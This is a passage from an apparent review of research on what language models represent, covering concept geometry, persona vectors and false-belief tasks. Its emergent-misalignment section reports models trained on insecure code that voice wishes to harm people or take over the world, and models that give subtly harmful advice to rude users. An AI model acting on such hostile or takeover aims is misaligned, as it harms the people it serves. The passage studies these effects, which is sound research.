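This structure also appears in the fixed token vectors of Gemma 3, where three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions on 28 axes. The figure was over 70% in Kozlowski and Boutyline's models. The layers may therefore clarify a structure that the token vectors already contain.

If two axes point in similar directions, moving a word along one should also move it along the other. Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this by changing a word's activation to

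w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f

where f is an axis scaled to length 1. For another axis g, also of length 1, the word's new position is

w′ · g = w · g + 0.33 ‖w‖ (f · g)

and f · g is the cosine between the axes. If the cosine is 0.5, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" also moves it towards "soft" by about a sixth of the length of its activation.

This is arithmetic and would hold for static embeddings too. The experiment tested whether the model's answers follow the same arithmetic. The researchers changed the activations only where the word appeared in the prompt, then compared the probabilities of "soft" and "hard" as the next word. The cosine between two axes strongly predicted both the direction and the size of the spillover. The spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale.

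The model therefore seems to use these directions when it answers, but it could have learned from word counts that beautiful things are often soft.

### The smell of a flower

The 32 scales mostly measure general qualities. Other surveys ask about people's bodily experience of things, which a model trained on text can't have. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with two such sets of human ratings covering about 4,442 words.

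The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, include ratings of how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, they rated how much they experience a "flower" by smelling and through actions of the torso.

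The researchers put these questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. At first, the models often replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

The models did best on ratings that don't concern a particular sense or body part. Their ratings of how good or bad a thing is had a correlation with average human ratings of 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. The models generally did worse on the senses and worst on actions, though GPT-4 reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

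A correlation is easier to judge when compared with how well people agree with each other. For each model and scale, the researchers compared how closely the model matched an individual person with how closely two people matched each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model matched people less well than people matched each other.

| Type of scale | Comparisons | No evidence of a worse match |
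|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or body part | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

All six cases in the last two rows came from GPT-4. The decline was also more gradual in some models than in others. When the researchers compared how whole sets of ratings arranged the words, the OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on the general scales, but much worse on actions. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and actions.

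GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. The researchers measured how strongly each scale is related to vision in people's ratings, then checked whether this predicted how much the newer models improved on it. The link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. Results for touch also improved, perhaps because people can see many of the things they touch.

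The images may have caused this, but the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, and the companies disclosed little about their training. Qihui Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so a model can reach that level without images.

### Sensory ratings from static embeddings

Qihui Xu and colleagues report no comparison with static embeddings, but a study of Chinese words suggests what such a comparison might show. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings on the same six senses and five body parts. They trained a linear formula to predict the ratings from static embeddings and tested it on words not used in training.

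The average correlation was 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. The formula predicted extreme ratings poorly. For example, people rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, but the formula predicted 3.0.

So word counts contain much information about the senses and even about bodily action, which makes it harder to blame the models' poor answers entirely on what text leaves out. However, the formula learned from thousands of the ratings, while GPT-3.5 answered without training on them. A fairer test would train the same formula on a base model's activations and on static embeddings for the same words. A base model would also avoid another problem with the study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which tested only post-trained models. They argue that post-training is unlikely to have changed their main findings, but they couldn't test this.

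### Concepts inferred from descriptions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave base models descriptions of concepts instead of the words for them, because a word such as "bat" can stand for more than one concept. A prompt contained a few descriptions, each followed by the right word, and ended with a new description. Given "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model had to continue with "moon".

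Given a description of a concept, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To test whether it was copying, the researchers included the same description among the examples with a meaningless label, such as a capital letter. The model copied the label when this was the only example, but increasingly gave the right word as they added correct examples for other concepts. Shuffling the words of a description made the predictions worse, so the model was using word order as well as the words themselves.

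The researchers then compared the model's activations just before the answer with human judgements. Their baselines included FastText and "sense vectors", which give each meaning of a word its own fixed vector.

| | FastText | Sense vectors | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words: correlation with people | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Odd one out of three: agreement with people | 43% | 50% | 52% |
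| Sorting objects into human categories: accuracy | 78% | 85% | 91% |

Random guessing would give 33% on the odd-one-out task, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. Sense vectors close about 70% of the gap between FastText and Llama on this task, so much of Llama's advantage may come from using the right meaning of each word. Llama's advantage in the first row is harder to explain this way. The word pairs in that test distinguish similarity from association. For instance, "coffee" and "cup" often appear together, but a cup isn't much like coffee.

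Llama also did well on the 52 pairs of category and property, such as animals and size, that Grand and colleagues had tested with GloVe. Its median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.47 for GloVe.

These results are the clearest signs that a base model matches human concepts better than static embeddings do. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because Llama's input was a full description and FastText's was a single word. A description of a cheetah, for example, may already mention that it is fast. Averaging the static embeddings of all the words in the description would be a stricter baseline, although it would lose the word order that Llama's predictions depend on.

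Llama erred most often when people had picked the odd one out by colour or texture. The researchers found the same gap when they used Llama's activations to predict brain responses to photographs of the objects. In the brain regions that process basic visual features, a map based on people's own similarity judgements explained more than the activations did. FastText explained little that Llama did not. On colour, Ningyu Xu and colleagues see a parallel between language models and people blind from birth.

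### Whether the model uses this structure

For each prompt, Ningyu Xu and colleagues calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of concepts. The similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 by 24 examples. The relations between concepts therefore stay much the same when the examples in the prompt change.

Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether base models rely on these relations. They first found a set of directions that held the concepts in a similar arrangement from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B to the late ones. Then they corrupted the description in a prompt, which lowered the probability of the right word, and restored only the part of the activation that lay along those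 directions. The score was

recovery = [log P(restored) − log P(corrupted)] / [log P(original) − log P(corrupted)]

At layer 42, recovery was 98%. For example, if the corruption had lowered the probability of "moon" from 0.8 to 0.001, that recovery would raise it to about 0.70.

In another test, the researchers calculated the difference between a model's activations for two concepts in one prompt. They rotated this difference to fit a second prompt with different examples, using a rotation learned from other concepts. Adding the rotated difference shifted the model's prediction from one concept's word to the other's, almost as strongly as adding a difference calculated from the second prompt itself. Adding random directions had much smaller effects.

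As with the time and space neurons, a static baseline is not relevant to these interventions. But the interventions all come from tasks in which the model infers a word from a few examples. Ningyu Xu and colleagues (2025) caution that models may not use the same structure when they write ordinary text.

### Robins, penguins and compression

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from Rosch's experiments and a similar study from 1978. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group the items by their vectors, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

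The language models' fixed token vectors scored about 0.45 on average, and their best layers about 0.55. Word2vec and GloVe scored about as high as many of those best layers. So the human categories can largely be recovered from word counts, and the language models add little on this test. In the base model OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

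Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's ratings of how typical the item was. In the fixed token vectors of most models that predict the next token, the correlation with these ratings was below 0.15. Word2vec, GloVe and some older networks did better, at about 0.25 to 0.40. In the layers that best separated the categories, the correlation was even lower than in the fixed vectors.

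This shows that the simple distance between "robin" and "bird" is a poor measure of typicality in these models, but the models may still contain the information. They might represent typicality along a direction different from the line between the two words, just as Grand and colleagues recovered size from the contrast between "big" and "small" rather than from closeness to "big". Shani and colleagues also didn't ask the models which bird is more typical.

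Models' answers follow some human patterns of typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models each name one member of various categories and compared their answers with people's. When asked for an occupation, 32% of models and 33% of people said "doctor". Across all the categories compared, 92% of the models' answers matched an answer that at least one person gave. Unlike the models, people listed as many examples as they could, and only their first counted. Many of the models were also post-trained, and a program that picks the word most strongly associated with "occupation" might match people's answers too.

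The other main claim by Shani and colleagues is that models compress concepts more than people do. They scored a grouping by adding two quantities:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is how many bits an item's group reveals about the item's identity. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' groups had lower scores than the human categories, which the researchers interpret as a preference for efficiency over detail.

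A small example shows a problem with this interpretation. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with "robin" at 1, "bat" at 2, "penguin" at 7 and "tuna" at 8. People put the two birds together, which gives a distortion of 9. K-means groups the animals that fly and those that swim, which gives a distortion of 0.25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so k-means gets the better total score, 1.25 against 10. But k-means minimises distortion, so its groups have an advantage over categories that people chose for other reasons. The lower scores may reflect the algorithm more than how models and people form concepts.

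### The same concept in different tasks

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether different tasks lead to the same map of concepts, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. In three separate tasks, people listed features and judged which things had them, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and rated how similar pairs were. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map and calculated how much of the variation in distances two maps shared.

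| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and pair ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and pair ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human maps agreed even though the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers came years later from Americans. GPT-3's pair ratings were the main source of disagreement. Its features and choices matched each other as closely as people's choices and pair ratings did. GPT-3 may have had trouble using a seven-point scale, which is a different problem from lacking stable concepts.

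GPT-3's feature map also shared 89% of the variation in the human feature map, more than word2vec did. But building GPT-3's map took 17,400 yes-or-no questions, one for each of 580 features of each of the 30 things, whereas word2vec had only one vector per word.

Suresh and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 may lack a stable core of concepts, because its representation of a word depends on the surrounding text. The later result from Llama 3 is evidence against this as a general explanation, since the relations between concepts barely changed from one set of examples to another, but that result comes from a single task. No one appears to have published a repeat of the three-task comparison with newer models, so it remains unclear how much of the inconsistency was specific to models of that time.

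Better models need not be more like people in every respect. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological experiments and found that larger models were not consistently closer to humans. In a memory task, for example, the models, like people, were fooled more by misleading near-matches than by ordinary items, but they raised far more false alarms on the ordinary items than people did.

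Most of these comparisons use average human answers, which hide differences between people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the words that people and three models associate with a given word. On a measure of variety, people scored 38.4 on average, while Mistral scored 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. Making the models' choices more random raised their scores to 33.8, 27.5 and 2.6, but also made their answers less typical of human ones. Human variety depends partly on who is answering, not just on randomness. For example, a bank clerk might respond to "interest" with "rate", and a child with "hobby".

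## Types of person

The words after "interest" are easier to predict once it is clear that a bank clerk is speaking. Writers usually don't say what kind of person they are, so a model may have to estimate this from the text to predict it well.

### Traits, roles, personas and stereotypes

Researchers often use several of these terms interchangeably, but the terms can refer to different things. Suppose Ruth is a physician who is blunt with everyone. Bluntness is a trait, a single disposition that appears in many situations. Being a physician is a role, a position that comes with certain tasks. At home, Ruth has the role of a parent instead.

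A persona is broader than a trait and lasts longer than a role. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines it as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Ruth can write formally to the hospital and casually to her friends and still have a single persona, because her persona and the situation together predict how she writes.

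A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are usually like, for example that physicians play golf, and it may be wrong about a particular physician, such as Ruth. Word counts reflect many stereotypes, so a model can mention golf after "physician" without having estimated anything about the writer. A model that had estimated Ruth's persona, including her bluntness, would predict blunt wording in a letter about her holiday, even if the letter never mentioned medicine.

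### Inferring who is speaking

Andreas explains why predicting text rewards a model for inferring what the author is like. Texts by many people contradict one another, but each text is mostly consistent, so what a person has already written is evidence about what they will write next.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, build on Andreas and write the idea as a mixture. With a limited number of types of speaker, it is

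P(u | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) P(u | c, z)

where c is the text so far, u is what comes next and z is the type of speaker. To apply the formula, one predicts what each type would write next and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the types that fit the text so far.

Suppose a forum post about joint pain comes from a physician with a probability of 0.8 and from a seller of herbal remedies with a probability of 0.2. Then the phrase "what doctors won't tell you" appears. A physician would write it at this point with a probability of 0.01, and a seller with a probability of 0.08. The probability that the writer is a seller rises to

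(0.2 × 0.08) / (0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.016 / 0.024 ≈ 0.67

The next word might be "detox", which has a probability of 0.001 if the writer is a physician and 0.02 if the writer is a seller. Before the phrase, the word's overall probability was 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048. After the phrase, it is 0.33 × 0.001 + 0.67 × 0.02, or about 0.0137. The new estimate of who the writer is also changes later predictions. A link to an online shop becomes more likely and a dose in milligrams less likely, even if neither appeared near that phrase in the training text.

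A table of pair counts would also raise the probability of "detox", since the phrase makes the word about 2.8 times as likely. The difference appears when the post contains several such phrases. Suppose each is eight times as likely to come from a seller, and the phrases are independent once the type of writer is fixed. A program that combines pair associations multiplies the probability by 2.8 for each phrase.

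| Phrases so far | Probability of a seller | "Detox", using the mixture | "Detox", adding associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.0137 | 0.0137 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.0189 | 0.0389 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.1108 |

After three phrases, the program gives "detox" a probability more than five times the rate at which even a seller would write it. The mixture's probability levels off just below 0.02, because by then the writer is almost certainly a seller and another clue adds little. The mixture uses the clues together to estimate the type of writer, so its probability for "detox" can't exceed a seller's rate.

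An ordinary text classifier could make the same estimate if someone had labelled thousands of posts by type of writer, but a language model has no such labels. The formula describes good predictions however the model makes them, so researchers have to look in the model's activations for an internal estimate of the writer.

### An encyclopedia with three types of author

Andreas looked for such an estimate using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each a list of statements by a single author, and trained an LSTM on them without any information about who wrote what.

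A linear probe on the activation at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. This may be close to the highest accuracy possible. If each token is one statement, and the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, one in 16 O-type authors will by chance start with five statements from the same set and look like one of the other types. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

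Andreas then started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, and it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So the network had formed an estimate of the author without author labels, and its predictions depended on that estimate. The task was easy, however, since simply counting statements would also identify the authors.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was positive or negative. By fixing the neuron's value at one extreme or the other, they could make the network write praise or complaints. But an opinion of one product is much narrower than a persona, and words such as "great" and "terrible" reveal it.

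### Many possible speakers at once

In the forum example, one phrase made a seller more likely without ruling out a physician. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares this kind of uncertainty to the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object before the first question, but a chatbot playing the same part never has to settle on one. Each answer it gives narrows the set of possible objects. Similarly, the start of a conversation fits many characters, and each line the chatbot produces excludes some of them. Shanahan and colleagues use the analogy to describe the model's output, not to claim that the model explicitly represents these characters.

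If a base model's output is a mixture over speakers, it should be about as varied as human writing. Kang and colleagues tested this with the base and post-trained versions of seven open-weight models, using conversations from sources such as Reddit and a restaurant and hotel booking dataset. They compared the probability each model gave to what people wrote next with the probability it gave to its own continuations. The two were nearly equal for base models. Post-trained models gave their own continuations a much higher probability than the human text, even when the prompt told them to write as the user.

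Kang and colleagues explain that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, because developers want one consistent voice. This result is a reason to use base models when studying which types of person a model can distinguish. Like other results based only on outputs, it doesn't show whether the model represents those types internally.

### How researchers compute a persona vector

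A more direct approach is to look for a direction in the model's activations. Anthropic's page on the 2025 paper that introduced *persona vectors* describes them as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Despite the name, each vector represents a single trait, such as evil or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tracked vectors for four traits through the pretraining of the base model OLMo-3-7B. The original persona vector method gives an assistant instructions about how to behave, which a base model may not follow. The researchers therefore wrote descriptions of a man called Alex, who wants to cause harm in one and has strong ethics in another. They gave the model a description and had it continue a neutral opening such as "If Alex found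 his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept only coherent continuations that fitted the description and averaged the activations over the words the model had produced. The vector for evil was the average for harmful Alex minus the average for ethical Alex. For steering, they scaled each vector to a fraction c of the average activation length at that layer, and c was 0.5 for most traits in the base model. They tested the steering on 20 new openings that didn't describe Alex's character and measured how many points the trait score rose.

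### When the vectors appear

The model's continuations were incoherent after 4.2 billion tokens, but after 12.6 billion, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the researchers could compute working vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness. The traits may be present earlier, since the method only works once the model can write about them.

Early in training, at 21 billion tokens, steering had a crude effect. For example, when asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would make things nobody else could make. When steered with the vector for evil, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

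The table gives the increase in the trait score, in points out of 100.

| Source of the vector → model steered | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens → same model | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | no vector |
| Final base model → same model | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion tokens → post-trained model | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | no vector |
| Final base model → post-trained model | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

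Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil appears early because it is common online and simple to express, while humour requires more skill with language. They didn't test this explanation against the training data. They also pushed less hard for humour (c = 0.3), so the comparison between traits isn't quite fair.

They also conclude that very early vectors still steer the finished assistant. The third row supports this for sycophancy but hardly for the other traits. The earliest vector for evil has a statistically significant but tiny effect, and vectors for impoliteness have no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. By the end of pretraining, however, the vectors for all four traits affect the assistant, so post-training doesn't erase the directions the base model learned.

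The directions themselves change, and the earliest vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the early and late vectors are related but far from identical. The evil character the model writes also changes, and Alex harms people for pleasure in more of the continuations.

The vector for evil also depends on the type of text used to compute it. The researchers computed two more vectors for evil, one from dialogues and one from short stories. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but they mostly worked across formats. For example, the vector from stories raised the score in dialogues by 25.5 points. The model therefore has several directions that produce evil characters.

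The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual base model trained on different data. They found the same general pattern but a different ranking of the traits. The earliest available version had been trained on 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of its pretraining, so the repeat can't confirm the figure of 0.22%. Vectors for evil and impoliteness worked from that version onwards. Vectors from the final base model raised the post-trained version's score by 29.8 points for sycophancy and 28.7 for impoliteness, but by only 4.5 for evil.

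### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied whole characters instead of single traits. They mapped human and nonhuman roles by the activations of models playing them, and found a direction with the default assistant at one end. According to Marks and colleagues, the characters closest to the assistant are helpful professionals, and steering a model away from the assistant end makes it respond as if it had forgotten that it is an AI. Some conversations, especially emotional ones, have a similar effect without steering.

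The same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. If so, the models learned to represent types of person during pretraining, and post-training placed the assistant among them.

### Character or vocabulary

Helpful professionals also tend to write politely and explain things step by step, so the assistant axis could partly represent a style of writing. The same objection applies to persona vectors. When harmful Alex gets angry, the continuation contains words such as "kill" and "suffering", and the vector is an average of the activations for those words. Adding the vector may just make violent words more likely, and a judge will probably score violent text as evil.

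Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls, one using a random vector of the same length and the other using the same continuations with shuffled labels, so that both groups contained harmful and ethical text. Neither had much effect, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. This rules out the possibility that any vector would have produced the same effects. But the controls don't show whether the real vectors capture character or only vocabulary, because a random vector favours no particular vocabulary and shuffling mixes the vocabularies of the two groups.

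The study reports no baseline that uses static word embeddings, although one would be easy to build. Researchers could average the static embeddings for each group of continuations, subtract one average from the other, and raise the probability of every word that lies in the resulting direction. If this made Alex seem as evil as the persona vector does, with equally coherent text, there would be little reason to call the persona vector a representation of character.

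Sycophancy would allow a sharper test. Sycophants usually praise, so a vector for sycophancy might only make praise more likely. Suppose a friend has written a good novel but is convinced that it is terrible. A vector for sycophancy would make Alex agree with her and criticise the novel, whereas a vector for praise would make Alex compliment it.

The closest existing test, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), concerns emotions. It uses 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one about grief, a table is set for two, with an untouched plate and an urn. Each of the eight emotions appeared in three topics, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a topic such as bereavement. In three base models and their post-trained versions, probes perfectly separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones. When identifying the emotion, they scored 1% to 7% lower on these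 scenes than on texts that contained emotion words, and the drop was smaller in larger models.

The models were therefore not just detecting words such as "devastated". But Keeman's baseline was a list of emotional keywords, which is too weak for the same reason as in the research on pain. It misses words such as "urn" and "untouched", which are not emotion words but often appear in sad texts.

### The persona selection model

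Marks and colleagues propose a general account of how characters learned in pretraining lead to an assistant. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, P(z). Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example, a prompt x with a reply y, as evidence about the assistant's persona:

P(z | x, y) ∝ P(z) P(y | x, z)

Personas that would give the reply become more likely and the others less likely, by the same calculation that made the physician likely to be a seller. One can predict what the assistant will do in a new situation by asking what the more likely personas would do.

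The account allows for many exceptions. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool. The assistant may be a range of personas rather than one, and the language model may play it badly. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 once denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two conflicting ideas of the assistant, one who answers "no" to trick questions and one who is good at arithmetic. This may be right, but if poor role-playing can explain any strange behaviour, such behaviour is only weak evidence against the theory. Predictions that would be surprising without the theory are a better test of it.

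### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained an assistant to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The assistant unexpectedly began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The persona selection model explains why training a language model on insecure code can also make it hostile on other subjects, treating the change as an inference about the assistant's character. Suppose the assistant initially has a 1% probability of being malicious. A malicious programmer puts a security flaw in half of all programs, and a well-meaning one in 1 in 100. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A malicious character also says hostile things about other subjects, so the training affects the model's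 answers on those subjects too.

If the user asks for a flawed program, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would supply one, so the flaw doesn't indicate which of them is writing. In 2025, researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, and the broad misalignment did not appear, as predicted. This is stronger evidence than the original effect, because a simple association between flawed code and hostile text would not explain why the request makes a difference.

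In a milder case of the same pattern, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also started to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38.

All of these experiments used post-trained models, but two results connect them to pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that a direction in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that a base model's activations for a test question help predict how misaligned the answer will be after the narrow training.

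Zhang and colleagues also stress that the misalignment is uneven, because the model answers some questions much worse than others. A model that had adopted one villainous character should be more consistent. Marks and colleagues can reply that they expect a range of personas, and that the question affects which one appears. They also caution that, in results like Wang's, directions that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will find disproportionately many of the old ones.

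To test the role of pretraining, Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens and inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, a character with a fixed set of values reflected on the text. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only near the end for others. After the same post-training, the first group did 19 percentage points better than the second on a test of risky choices in moral dilemmas. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character.

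This fits the idea that post-training selects a persona that already exists. However, the same special marker introduced every comment and, later, the assistant's replies. The marker may have helped connect the two, and ordinary text contains nothing like it.

### Quirks from stories

The results of *Story Imprinting* (2026) fit the persona selection model less well. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a post-trained model, on 8,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In half, the helper is polite and useful but starts talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, the helper is dismissive and talks about crows instead. A second set of stories swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

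In ordinary chats afterwards, when a user told the assistant not to do something, it brought up the helpful character's animal about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. Harmful habits spread in the same way. GPT-4.1 read 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. It then gave harmful advice in 16% of chats with rude users and in none with polite ones.

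Under the persona selection model, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would produce it. Here the assistant writes a story at a user's request about a man who is obsessed with bees. This is evidence that the assistant is a storyteller, not that it is obsessed with bees. Pretraining data is also unlikely to contain a type of person who changes the subject to bees on hearing "don't".

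In the mixture formula, emergent misalignment looks like a change in P(z | c), the probability of each type of speaker, while the stories seem to change P(u | c, z), what a given type of speaker says. The model apparently learned that helpful people talk about bees, and the assistant is close enough to a helpful person to do the same. Marks and colleagues could extend their account to cover this, as they do for new skills, but the effect doesn't follow from the idea of selecting an existing persona.

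The experiments nevertheless support the view that models distinguish types of person. When instructions made the assistant dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal. The pattern also largely held in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which the researchers trained on the stories and then prompted with sample dialogues to play a helpful or a dismissive character. The pattern was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text similar to pretraining data.

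Word patterns might still explain these results, although the researchers argue that they can't because both animals follow the same trigger. Helpful and dismissive people use different words, so a model could associate polite words with bees and then talk about bees in any polite conversation. A similar doubt applies to another experiment, in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration describes body language that suggests dislike. The trained model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 66% when the body language suggested enjoyment. The narration never states the preference, but it places gloomy descriptions next to mentions of spreadsheets.

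A third experiment is harder to explain by vocabulary. The stories were identical except for the name of a university on objects such as a cup or a sweatshirt. Helpers from universities such as Yale had one quirk, and those from less prestigious universities had another. In later chats unrelated to universities, GPT-4.1 showed the first quirk 49.6% of the time and the second 21.7%. The model seems to treat the assistant as more like a Yale graduate, perhaps because both are knowledgeable about technical subjects. Post-training may have created that resemblance. Repeating the test on a base model, with sample dialogues between an expert and a beginner, would show whether pretraining alone connects expertise with Yale.

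## What one person knows and another does not

Two people of the same type can still say different things if one of them has missed something. In a story from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home wanting to serve the wine, and the story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The right next word is "garage", although the wine is in the fridge.

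Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and since 1983 they have used such tasks with children to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop this ability between four and six. In the best-known version of the task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. In a true-belief version of the wine story, David is at home when Marta moves the wine, and the right word is "fridge".

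### Why word association is not enough

Trott and colleagues used 192 passages in which each place is mentioned exactly twice, and varied which place was mentioned first and which was mentioned last. A program that always picks the place mentioned first, or always the place mentioned last, gets half of the passages right.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses another pair of stories, in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one story but not in the other. Each story comes with a statement about what is in the pitcher, and the task is to decide whether Noor believes it.

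| | "It contains almond milk" | "It contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Noor believes it | Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | Noor doesn't believe it | Noor believes it |

Suppose a linear probe uses the sum of the word vectors. Replacing "almond" with "oat" in the statement then changes the probe's score by the same amount in both rows. But the score must fall in the top row and rise in the bottom row for all four cases to be labeled correctly, so the probe can get at most three right. The same is true if it uses the average of the vectors.

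A more flexible program could learn a rule that combines the words, such as "choose the old contents if the story contains 'does not see'". Such a rule would solve Noor's case and many others without a concept of belief.

### Early successes and failures

In 2023, Michal Kosinski tested GPT models on variations of classic false-belief tasks and concluded that they did about as well as nine-year-olds. The version of the study published in 2024 used 40 specially written tasks with control stories, and GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds.

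Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). One of Kosinski's stories had a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who reads the label without looking inside should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the model still answered "chocolate".

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed false-belief stories a little at a time to find out which step the models were missing. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. They may therefore have been able to keep track of a character's belief once they had worked it out. The failure still matters, because knowing that people believe what they see is a large part of understanding belief.

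*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both got nearly all the ordinary false-belief tasks right. GPT-4 recognised irony better than people did, but both GPT models had trouble with faux pas, remarks that people make because they don't know something. Llama 2 did at least as well as people on faux pas, but possibly only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know.

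### Harder tests and newer models

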